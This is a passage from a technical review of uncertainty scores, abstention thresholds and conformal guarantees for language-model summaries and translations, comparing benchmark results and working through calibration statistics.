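| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| NLI model, with the source as premise | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Distance of the output from training data | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and distances combined | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.256 means perplexity ranks about 63% of pairs correctly, and 0.068 means about 53%. With 100 summaries, chance typically moves the correlation by around 0.07, so perplexity may have been useless on dialogue.

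The distance score averages the model's internal vectors over a text and measures how far the average lies from those of the training examples:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the averaged vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training vectors. Ren and colleagues then subtract the same distance to a broad collection of web text. Suppose that vectors had only one dimension, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 for the training data, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 for the web text. A text at 2.5 would get 0.25 − 1.56 = −1.31, which marks it as familiar. A text at 5 would get 9 − 6.25 = 2.75, which marks it as unfamiliar.

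Part of the improvement on mixed data comes from recognising the type of text. The average rating, rescaled so that 1 is the maximum, was 0.70 for BBC summaries and 0.38 for dialogue summaries, so a score can predict quality just by detecting dialogue. But the combination also raised the correlation within the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 0.186 to 0.402, which detecting dialogue can't explain. On BBC articles the combination didn't help, and the source-based NLI check did best.

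The combined scores gave the highest average rating at almost every abstention rate. A system using the sum of the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance withheld Reddit and dialogue summaries first, and hardly any news summaries until it was withholding more than 30% of all outputs. The areas under the curves were close, at 0.458 for perplexity and 0.481 for the best combination. These raw areas are hard to interpret without the oracle's area, a problem that PRR solves.

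For English-to-French translation, combining perplexity with the input's distance raised the correlation with an automatic quality measure from 0.286 to 0.361 on mixed data. Distance alone was better than perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of translations.

Distance was a weak score in LM-Polygraph, which measured it from 1,000 training examples of each task. Its PRR was 0.10 and 0.05 for two models on XSum, and close to 0 on translation when judged by COMET. The test inputs resembled the training examples, so there was little difference to detect. Distance is better suited to flagging unfamiliar inputs than to ranking ordinary ones. Developers rarely have a large language model's training data, but they could measure distance from their own calibration set instead.

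### One benchmark, several winners

LM-Polygraph tested about 30 scores on two open models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2, neither tuned to follow instructions. The table shows PRR, with the curve stopped at 50%, for XSum summaries and German-to-English translations. Each cell gives Stable LM first and Mistral second. Here AlignScore, the entailment-based checker from the section on summaries, compares the output with a reference. COMET predicts human ratings of translations.

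| Score | XSum, by AlignScore | Translation, by COMET | Translation, by AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.09 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| Perplexity | 0.02 / −0.15 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.14 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.41 / −0.33 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.10 / 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.08 / 0.11 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.15 |
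| SAR | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.15 / 0.18 |
| DegMat with entailment | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.41 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
| P(True) | −0.25 / −0.19 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.01 |

Mean token entropy averages the model's uncertainty about each next word-piece. SAR combines the probabilities of several samples, giving more weight to the words that matter most for meaning and to samples that resemble the others.

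On XSum, the scores based on a single output's probabilities were close to random or worse, and the sample-based scores performed best. Semantic entropy was almost identical to Monte Carlo sequence entropy, as one would expect if grouping the summaries by meaning left most of them in a group of their own.

The best score for translation depended on the quality measure. With COMET, sequence probability and SAR did best for Stable LM, and mean token entropy did best for Mistral. With AlignScore, DegMat did much better than every other score in the table for both models. DegMat and AlignScore both measure entailment, so they may make the same errors, which would make DegMat look better than it is.

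An even larger disagreement appeared on XSum with a score called conditional pointwise mutual information, which accounts for how probable some of the words would be without the source. Its PRR on Stable LM's summaries was 0.61 when quality was measured by ROUGE-L (word overlap with the reference), but 0.04 when it was measured by AlignScore.

P(True), the probability that a model answers "True" when asked whether its output is true, did worse on XSum than every other score in the table except mean token entropy. The benchmark also asked models to state a numerical confidence, but only on question answering. With GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence beat sample-based scores on multiple-choice questions, with best PRRs of 0.44 and 0.32 respectively, but did worse on two sets of free-form answers. Larger models may judge their own summaries better than the small models tested on XSum.

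### Length bins that mix tasks

LM-Polygraph also pools the outputs from all its tasks and both models and groups them by length. The table gives the PRR of five scores for each length range.

| Length in characters | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | DegMat with entailment | DegMat with non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
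| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

In these results, probability works for short outputs and graded entailment for long ones, but the difference may be due to the task rather than the length. The shortest outputs are mostly multiple-choice letters, while the longer ones include translations, summaries and worked solutions to maths problems.

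Pooling datasets probably inflates the figures too. DegMat reaches 0.77 and 0.78 in two of the longer bins, but its best result by AlignScore on any single summarisation or translation dataset is 0.31. The average AlignScore was 0.03 to 0.07 for summaries and 0.81 to 0.85 for translations, so in a bin that contains both, a score can do very well just by giving summaries a higher uncertainty than translations. The per-dataset figures are a better guide for a developer who wants to rank summaries against other summaries.

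The gap between the two versions of DegMat is more informative, since both were tested on the same mixture. The entailment version led slightly on outputs of a few characters and by 0.43 on the longest. This agrees with Bouchard and colleagues' results for the claims in long texts.

Length also biases the probability scores directly. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025), uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with output length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell, even though dividing by length should have removed its effect. Translation quality barely depended on length, so in translation these trends do not reflect quality.

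The proposed correction fits a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, and uses the difference from that line as the corrected score. Suppose the line is 2 + 0.4 × length. A translation of 30 word-pieces with an uncertainty of 16 is 2 above the line, and one of 60 word-pieces with an uncertainty of 24 is 2 below it. The raw score rates the longer translation as more doubtful, and the corrected score reverses the order. Fitting the line needs no quality labels except for summarisation, where longer XSum summaries were slightly better and the correction should preserve that trend. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* reports that corrected scores ranked outputs better on translation, summarisation and maths.

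### Combining probability with consistency

Probability and agreement between samples can fail on different outputs, so several methods combine them. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the two:

uncertainty = u × (1/M) Σ (1 − g(y, yᵢ)),

where u is the negative log-probability or perplexity of the output y, and g is its similarity to each of M other samples. If one summary has u = 0.4 and an average similarity of 0.8 to the samples, its uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Another summary with u = 0.3 and an average similarity of 0.3 gets 0.21, so it ranks as more doubtful although the model gave it a higher probability.

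The formula uses only comparisons between the samples and the output that the user would see. Ten samples therefore require ten comparisons, whereas DegMat requires 90 because it compares every pair in both directions. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the same quantity to choose an output, returning the candidate with the lowest average dissimilarity to the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) also evaluates that risk as a score for abstaining.

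The next table gives PRR for outputs generated by always taking the most likely next token. The three figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The translation figures are averages over French-to-English and German-to-English.

| Score | Translation, by COMET | XSum, by AlignScore against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.40 / 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.29 / 0.20 |
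| Perplexity | 0.39 / 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.37 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.34 / 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.16 |
| DegMat | 0.30 / 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.20 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.52 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.26 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.48 / 0.47 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.29 / 0.23 |

Multiplying by dissimilarity improved both probability scores on both tasks for every model. The gains were about 0.04 to 0.15 on translation and smaller on average on XSum, where dissimilarity alone was nearly useless for Llama and Mistral (PRRs of 0.02 and 0.05). When the system instead returned the most probable of several random samples, multiplying by dissimilarity still helped in most cases, but it slightly lowered the PRR of perplexity for Llama's summaries.

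These XSum results contradict those in LM-Polygraph. Both papers tested a version of Mistral 7B, but sequence probability scored 0.06 in LM-Polygraph and 0.29 in *CoCoA*, while semantic entropy scored 0.28 and 0.01 respectively. The most likely reason is that the papers defined quality differently. LM-Polygraph compared each summary with a reference, and by that standard nearly every summary was bad. *CoCoA* compared summaries with the source article, and their average scores were 0.80 to 0.85.

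A model that copies sentences from the article would produce this reversal, because copied text tends to have a high probability and is faithful, but often differs from the reference. This explanation is untested, and the papers may differ in other settings. Still, the relevant test of faithfulness is comparison with the source, and probability does better on that test than agreement between samples.

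The choice of similarity measure also depends on the task. For German-to-English translation with Llama, replacing a general model of sentence similarity with NLI entailment lowered the PRR of CoCoA with sequence probability from 0.58 to 0.47. On XSum, using AlignScore as the similarity measure often gave better results, but AlignScore was also the quality metric there.

### Which score to try first

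For summaries, a source-based check is the best starting point because it tests faithfulness directly and needs no access to the model. Its ranking of BBC summaries was also closer to human ratings than perplexity's was. The scores in this section supplement that check.

| Task | Word probabilities available? | Budget for extra samples? | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes | Yes | CoCoA with sequence probability |
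| Translation | Yes | No | Perplexity, corrected for length |
| Translation | No | Yes | Average similarity of the translation to the samples |
| Translation | No | No | A learned quality estimator that reads the source |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | Source-based check and CoCoA |
| Summary | Yes | No | Source-based check and sequence probability |
| Summary | No | Either | Source-based check alone |

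Agreement between samples predicted the faithfulness of summaries poorly for two of the three models, so it isn't recommended in the table for summarisation when probabilities are unavailable. For translation it was a reasonable score by itself, with an average PRR of about 0.4. Samples should be used only for scoring, because returning a random one would lose more quality than most of these scores could recover. On XSum, Llama's average AlignScore was 0.85 when it always took the most likely next word-piece and 0.61 for a single random sample.

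Semantic entropy is a poor first choice for either task because it takes as much compute as graded similarity and saturates. Stated confidence takes little compute, so it is reasonable to test on a large current model, but the results above give no reason to expect it to work well on summaries or translations. If users may submit unfamiliar kinds of text, a distance score is worth adding as a separate check on the input.

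All these recommendations are based on small open models from 2024 or earlier, and the differences between the leading scores are often smaller than those between models. A developer who has labelled outputs from the model they are using should compare two or three scores on them. Lee and colleagues' algorithm does this automatically for question answering.

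## Collecting calibration data and setting the threshold

A selection score ranks outputs, but choosing a threshold requires labelled outputs. Annotators must judge the model's own summaries and translations against the source rather than a reference, and its open-ended text against evidence.

### What to record

| Task | What the labeller compares | A possible rule for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | The answer and a reference answer | The answer entails the reference |
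| Summary | The summary and its source | The source supports every sentence |
| Translation | The translation and its source, with the surrounding text | No serious error, addition or omission |
| Open-ended text | Each claim and the evidence found for it | The evidence supports every claim |

Each record should also include the passages that labellers marked, each labeller's separate judgement, and the model version, prompt and sampling settings used to generate the output. The marked passages let a developer change the rule later, for example from "no unsupported sentence" to "no unsupported drug dose", without relabelling everything.

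The inputs should be a random sample of what users submit. Several public datasets in earlier sections are unsuitable because their makers picked suspicious translations, or articles on which earlier checkers disagreed.

A new model, prompt or sampling setting requires new outputs and new labels, as with Lee and colleagues' question-answering method. Bedi and colleagues repeated their whole procedure for four summarisers, each time with a 15% limit on the share of documents containing an unflagged hallucination. To meet this limit on consultation notes, the system had to flag 14% of Llama 3.3 70B's sentences and 62% of GPT-5's. Changing only the selection score takes less work, because the developer can compute the new score for the stored outputs and reuse the existing labels.

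### When labellers disagree

Errors are rare in good outputs, so labellers can agree on almost every sentence and still disagree about most of the errors. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, two clinicians checked 228 sentences from summaries of hospital stays and gave 96% of them the same label. But one clinician marked 12 sentences as hallucinated and the other marked 6, and they agreed on only 4 of these. The error rate is 1.8% if both clinicians have to mark a sentence and 6.1% if one is enough.

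The two clinicians agreed on whether a whole summary contained any hallucination for only 10 of 16 summaries. A developer should therefore decide how to settle disagreements before looking at any scores. The cautious choice is to count an output as wrong if either labeller marks it as wrong.

Labellers can also disagree about omissions because they need different things from a summary. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* suggests that a doctor and an administrator could label the same clinical notes separately and each get their own threshold.

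### Turning grades into yes or no

Annotators often grade quality on a scale, but the binomial bound requires yes-or-no labels, so someone must choose a cut-off, which can be more lenient than it sounds. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) compared machine-written chest X-ray reports with radiologists' reports. A program called CheXbert reduced each report to 14 yes-or-no findings, and a generated report counted as correct if at least 12 matched. A report could miss two findings, such as a fracture and a collapsed lung, and still pass.

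*Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva and Martins, 2023) uses human ratings of translations, standardised for each annotator. This corrects for strict and generous raters, but a translation that scores 0 has then received that annotator's average rating, and it may not be good enough to publish.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) avoids the cut-off by controlling an average risk. The risk can be any number from 0 to 1, such as the share of findings that a report gets wrong. An average risk of 5% could mean that every report gets 5% of its findings wrong, or that one report in twenty is completely wrong.

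### How many labelled outputs a threshold needs

Some systems choose the threshold that performs best on labelled data. Goswami and Kurra, for instance, took the one with the highest F1 among those with at least 70% precision, which gave 0.377 for summaries and 0.421 for dialogue. Such a threshold may work well, but it doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the error rate.

To get a bound, suppose a developer fixes one threshold in advance and it accepts n calibration outputs, none of them wrong. If the true error rate were θ, the chance of this would be (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting that chance equal to δ gives the upper bound

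1 − δ^(1/n).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 5.03% for 58 accepted outputs without an error and 4.95% for 59, so 59 are enough to certify an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Only accepted outputs count towards this total, so a threshold that accepts 40% of outputs would need about 148 labelled outputs.

A few errors are tolerable if there is more data. If 4 of 200 accepted outputs are wrong, the observed error rate is 2% and the binomial bound is 4.5%, which still meets the limit. A fifth error would raise the bound to 5.2%.

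Developers usually want to try several thresholds and keep the lowest one that passes. The simplest correction for testing several thresholds is to divide δ by the number tested, as in the question-answering procedure. The table shows how many accepted outputs are then needed to certify a threshold at 5% with 95% confidence.

| Wrong outputs among those accepted | One threshold | Ten thresholds | 200 thresholds |
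|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 104 | 162 |
| 1 | 93 | 146 | 211 |
| 4 | 181 | 248 | 326 |

With ten thresholds, the bound for 4 errors in 200 outputs rises from 4.5% to 6.2%, which is over the limit.

A developer can avoid this by choosing a threshold on one set of labelled outputs and testing it once on another, or by testing thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stopping at the first failure. Each test in the fixed order can use the full δ, because the procedure can go wrong only by passing the first unsafe threshold it reaches. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this method with a grid of 200 thresholds. The strictest threshold must accept enough outputs to be able to pass. If it accepts only 20, the binomial bound is 14% even with no errors, so a search with a 5% limit ends immediately.

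The choice of bound also affects how much calibration data is needed. Hoeffding's bound, one of three that Kotte compares, adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. It works for graded risks as well as yes-or-no labels, but it needs 738 accepted outputs without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 59 for the binomial bound. At strict limits, it certified 51 of Kotte's 716 test settings, and the best alternative certified 80.

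No bound helps if the model is wrong too often. Kotte shows that when a share μ of outputs is wrong and the limit is α, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs, even with a perfect score. With a 5% limit, that was more than a third of the 25-claim texts described earlier. A small pilot sample can therefore show whether a limit is realistic before anyone labels a full calibration set.

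### Claims from the same document

A developer who labels 20 biographies with 30 claims each has 600 labels. If all the claims were correct and independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.5%. But claims in the same biography share a subject, and an early mistake can cause later ones. In the extreme case, where the claims in each biography are either all right or all wrong, there are only 20 independent examples and the bound is 14%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, but the binomial formula can't be used to calculate it because it assumes independence.

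It is safer to treat each document as one example. Its label can be "correct" or "wrong", or a number such as the share of its claims that are wrong. The guarantee then covers the average over documents.

Documents can also be related, for instance when two records describe the same patient. Bedi and colleagues found that such repeats made up at most 1.2% of their documents, and that removing them changed the measured error rates by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Repeats would matter more in a collection with ten summaries of each article.

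### Choosing from a batch with Conformal Alignment

Lee and colleagues set a threshold once and apply it to every later output. Conformal Alignment instead looks at a batch of new outputs and decides which of them to return:

1. Label a set of the model's outputs as correct or wrong, and split the set at random into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Train a simple classifier on the training part to predict whether an output is correct. It can combine several selection scores.
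3. Use the classifier to score the calibration outputs and the new outputs.
4. Give each new output the p-value (1 + w)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration outputs and w is how many wrong ones scored at least as high as the new output.
5. Sort the m new p-values, find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and return the k outputs with the smallest p-values. This is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method.

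Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs, and only one wrong output scored higher than a new output. The new output's p-value is 2/100 = 0.02. If five new outputs have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, and α is 10%, their limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the system returns the first three outputs.

Under the theorem, the expected share of wrong outputs among those returned is at most α. This requires the calibration and new outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and batches, whereas Lee and colleagues' guarantee has a separate confidence level.

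The batch should be fairly large, because with a single new output, the theorem limits only the chance that the output is both returned and wrong. A system that returned 20% of its outputs and got half of those wrong would meet a 10% limit on that chance.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions and the chest X-ray reports, repeating each experiment 500 times. The average error rates stayed within the limits. With a 5% limit on the trivia questions, the method returned about half of the correct answers from Llama 2 13B but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. Treating a model's stated confidence as a probability led to error rates above the limits and also returned fewer of the correct answers.

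The method returned a smaller share of the correct X-ray reports than of the correct trivia answers. About 500 labelled reports were enough, and using 2,000 helped only slightly. Since 70% of the labels went into training, a set of 500 reports left only 150 for calibration.

The X-ray experiment shows that the method can handle outputs longer than a sentence. However, its labels still came from comparing each report with one expert's report, so the experiment didn't test judgements made against a source.

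### Intervals for translation quality

In translation, calibration data can show how far to trust a quality estimate. Zerva and Martins start with COMET's predicted rating and an estimate of its uncertainty. For each calibration translation, they divide the gap between the human and predicted ratings by the uncertainty. With 99 translations and a target of 90%, they take the 90th-smallest ratio. If that ratio is 1.4, a new translation with a predicted rating of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 gets the interval 0.3 ± 0.7. On average, at least 90% of such intervals will contain the human rating.

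The correction can be large. One popular method estimates uncertainty by rerunning the model with parts of it switched off at random. Its intervals contained the human rating only 23.8% of the time before calibration and 90.0% after.

This average hid large differences between 16 language pairs. With the same uncertainty estimate, the intervals contained the human rating for 98% of English-to-Chinese translations but only 81% of Tamil-to-English ones. Calibrating each language pair separately brought both to about 90%.

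The intervals for the worst translations were harder to correct. They contained the human rating less than half the time, and grouping translations by quality before calibrating still left that rate far below 90%. In use, a system has to group translations by predicted quality, so a bad translation that is predicted to be good ends up in the wrong group.

These intervals also don't give a safe rule for choosing which translations to return. Suppose a system returns only translations whose whole interval lies above some minimum quality. If 100 of 1,000 intervals miss the human rating and the system returns 200 translations, up to half of the returned translations could have intervals that miss. Gui and colleagues show that this applies to prediction sets in general, since a guarantee for all outputs doesn't carry over to a selected subset. To use the procedure on new texts, a developer would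 also have to replace COMET with a quality estimator that needs no reference. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) used a related method on six language pairs and found that it, too, works best when the data are exchangeable.

### Guarantees for summaries

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* calibrates on 100 documents per dataset. For each document, the method finds the highest threshold at which the extracted summary keeps the required share of important sentences. To let at most 10% of new summaries keep less than that share, it uses the tenth-lowest of the 100 thresholds.

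This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as does the one that Bedi and colleagues give for hallucinations. Their rule accepts a threshold if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k of the n calibration documents contain an unflagged hallucination. With 99 documents and a 15% limit, k can be as high as 14. A binomial bound with 95% confidence would allow only 8. The weaker, average guarantee is therefore much easier to meet.

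For omissions, Bedi and colleagues require 95% confidence, so they need at least 19 calibration documents for a 15% limit. With more calibration documents, the system can meet the same limit while showing clinicians fewer source sentences as possible omissions. On consultation notes, it had to show 34 sentences per document when calibrated on 25 documents, and 17 when calibrated on 75.

They also tested abstaining on whole summaries, again with a 15% limit. The rule withheld a summary if its sentences had low average support in the source. The table's last column is the second figure divided by the share of summaries returned, so it is approximate.

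| Summaries of | Withheld | Returned with a hallucination, as a share of all summaries | As a share of returned summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 59.3% | 15.9% | 39% |
| Hospital stays | 56.8% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Radiology findings | 28.7% | 14.9% | 21% |
| Full discharge records | 78.5% | 14.7% | 68% |
| Biomedical articles | 27.5% | 14.6% | 20% |

The guarantee covers the middle figure, which is close to 15% everywhere, but about two thirds of the discharge summaries that a user would see contain a hallucination. Bai and Jin call the first quantity the marginal deployment risk and the second the selective deployment risk, and they treat controlling each as a separate goal. With yes-or-no labels, the selective deployment risk is a false discovery rate, and it usually matters more to someone reading a returned summary.

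### When a model supplies the labels

Bedi and colleagues' guarantee limits only the errors that GPT-5, their main labeller, would find. To test whether the limit also holds for errors that clinicians find, they applied the same thresholds to the 46 documents that clinicians had labelled. By the clinicians' labels, 9% to 11% of these documents contained an unflagged hallucination, which is within the limit. Of the 15 consultation notes, however, only one contained an unflagged hallucination by GPT-5's labels, compared with three (20%) by one clinician's labels and four (27%) by the other's. Fifteen notes are too few for a firm conclusion, but GPT-5 had found only about half of the sentences that the clinicians marked in them.

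Missing labels do the most harm when the selection score misses the same hallucinations. Bedi and colleagues removed some hallucination labels from the calibration data for discharge records. Removing 20% at random raised the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination from 12.8% to 15.9%. In a worst-case test, they removed labels mainly from sentences that the scoring model had approved, and the share reached 27.1%. Such an overlap could occur in practice because the labelling and scoring models were closely related.

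Automatic labels are cheap, though. Summarising, labelling and scoring 100 documents cost Bedi and colleagues between $0.58 for radiology reports and $114 for discharge records. A reasonable compromise is to label everything automatically and have people check a random sample, much as in Lee and colleagues' pseudo-labelling method. For example, the automatic labels might support a 5% limit on the error rate with 95% confidence. People then check 100 new outputs that pass the threshold. If they find no errors that the labelling model missed, then missed errors affect at most 3% of returned outputs, also with 95% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives a true error rate of at most 8%, with 90% confidence.

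### When the inputs change

A certified threshold can fail on new kinds of input. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets for tasks such as question answering and finding names in text. In the 16 transfers where the model's error rate was above the target, the thresholds missed the target 14 times.

The effect was milder for summaries: when Bedi and colleagues moved omission thresholds between their five medical datasets, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the 15% limit. Error rates before transfer were between 2% and 10%, which left room for some deterioration. Hallucination thresholds had less room, and when the team calibrated on short discharge records and tested on long ones, 17.5% of documents contained an unflagged hallucination, probably because longer documents have more places for one.

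Weighting the calibration examples can restore the guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed, and Bai and Jin extend their method to do this. Suppose 20% of the calibration articles are long, but 50% of the articles users now submit are long. Each long calibration article then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each short one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This assumes that the chance of an error on a given article is the same as before. Weighting can't help with a kind of text that the calibration set doesn't contain.

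### Learning from users after release

A system can also keep adjusting its threshold as users rate its outputs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* presents ExAUL, an algorithm that keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds. For each question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights, then either returns the answer or abstains. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a returned answer changes the weights.

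One rating gives feedback on many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.7 gets a thumbs-down, the algorithm penalises every threshold up to 0.7, because each would have returned that answer. If the algorithm abstains, it learns only that higher thresholds would have abstained too, and it gets no feedback on whether the answer was correct.

The guarantee holds even if questions don't come from a fixed distribution, but it tightens slowly. After 30,000 rated questions, the 95% confidence bound on the error rate is still about 7.5 percentage points above the target, even if the system returned every answer. The bound is higher if the system often abstains.

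Results were better than this worst case. In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions. The target was 10%, and the error rate without abstention was about 19%. When 80% of the questions came from the harder of two datasets, the error rate was still 13.8% after 60,000 questions.

Kotte also tested a threshold that adjusts to feedback, and it missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, the same number as the fixed thresholds. But the update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after errors, which would release more outputs, so this result is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general.

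Both papers tested short answers or structured outputs, and ExAUL's feedback came from language models. In its question-answering tests, the model giving feedback was given the correct answer, and its feedback matched human labels 92% of the time. Real users rate few outputs, and people reading a summary have often not read the source, so they cannot notice omissions. Their thumbs-up may only mean that the summary is clear and plausible. Corrections from people who work with both texts, such as translation editors or clinicians who sign off discharge summaries, would be much closer to the labels the method assumes.

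## Removing or softening doubtful parts

Withholding a whole text discards its correct statements along with the wrong ones. When Bedi and colleagues' system could only accept or reject complete summaries, it withheld most of those made from full discharge records. A system can instead delete the doubtful statements, make them less specific, rewrite them, or flag them for a person to check.

Deleting the lowest-scoring claims makes a text more accurate, as the section on open-ended text showed. That filter did not guarantee a limit on the remaining errors, but calibrating its threshold on labelled responses can provide that guarantee.

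### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the standard method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It starts with a set of the model's responses, split into claims, each with a confidence score and a label marking it correct or wrong.

1. For each calibration response, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is correct. This "safe threshold" is the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim, or 0 if nothing is wrong.
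2. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted chance of an error.
3. In each new response, keep only the claims that score above this threshold, and merge them into readable text.

Suppose a calibration biography has five claims with scores of 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, and the third and fifth are wrong. Its safe threshold is 0.60, because keeping only claims that score above 0.60 removes both wrong ones. This keeps the first two claims but also removes the fourth, which is correct.

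Here are the safe thresholds of nine invented biographies:

| Biography | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe threshold | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

If α is 20%, the formula gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the filter uses the eighth value, 0.60. If α is 10%, it uses the ninth, 0.85. If α is 5%, it needs a tenth value, which doesn't exist, so the filter must delete everything. A 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration responses.

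Suppose the model writes that Edith Marlow was an architect (0.95), designed public libraries (0.70), was born in 1931 (0.50) and taught in Leeds (0.30). With α at 20%, the user sees "Edith Marlow was an architect who designed public libraries." With α at 10%, the user sees only "Edith Marlow was an architect."

The proof assumes that the new response comes from the same distribution as the other nine. Its safe threshold is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case, filtering at 0.60 removes every wrong claim.

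Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelling the claims themselves. They scored each claim by how many of five further samples supported it. The approximate results were:

| Task | Responses without an error, unfiltered | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
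| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

### What the guarantee covers

An 80% target means that at least 80% of filtered responses should contain no wrong claim. It is not a target for the share of claims that are correct. The target applies on average over inputs and possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto split their data in half at random, the share of error-free responses varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each half had only 25 responses.

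An empty response contains no wrong claims, so it counts as a success. In one example, the filter deleted a whole biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the system suggested using a search engine instead.

Strict factuality targets can leave most responses empty. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered doubtful claims from answers that required several searches, each building on the last. They tested two small models on 60 questions from each of three datasets. With a 95% target, filtering raised the share of responses with no unsupported claims from between 55.6% and 76.0% to between 95.8% and 97.2%. However, it kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of responses had any content left.

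An empty response cannot contain an unsupported claim, so all the failures must be among the non-empty ones. In the setting with the fewest non-empty responses, they made up 9.7% of the total, and between 2.8% and 4.2% of all responses contained an unsupported claim. Roughly 29% to 43% of the non-empty responses therefore contained one, about the same as without the filter. These figures are rough because each test used only 30 questions, but the same gap appears in Bedi and colleagues' discharge summaries.

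The most direct way to delete fewer claims is to score them more accurately, because when a wrong claim scores high, the filter has to remove every claim that scores below it. Rehman and Yeh's score multiplied a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. Similarity is a poor test of names and dates, as the translation detectors showed, which may explain why the filter had to delete so much.

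In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) learned weights for combining four scores so that the filter would keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, filtering with the combined score kept 39% of claims, compared with 24% using only agreement between samples.

### Guarantees for different kinds of input

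A filter can meet its target on average but miss it on one kind of question. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold on eight categories of text by Gemma 3 12B. The target was for 80% of filtered responses to be free of errors, but the result was 88% for movies and only 65% for artworks.

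The simplest solution is a separate threshold for each category, if the system can recognise the category and has enough labelled examples of it. Cherian and colleagues instead fit a formula that predicts the safe threshold from features of the prompt and response. With a 90% target, the fit penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so about 90% of safe thresholds end up at or below the prediction. If the formula has a term for each category, the guarantee holds within every category.

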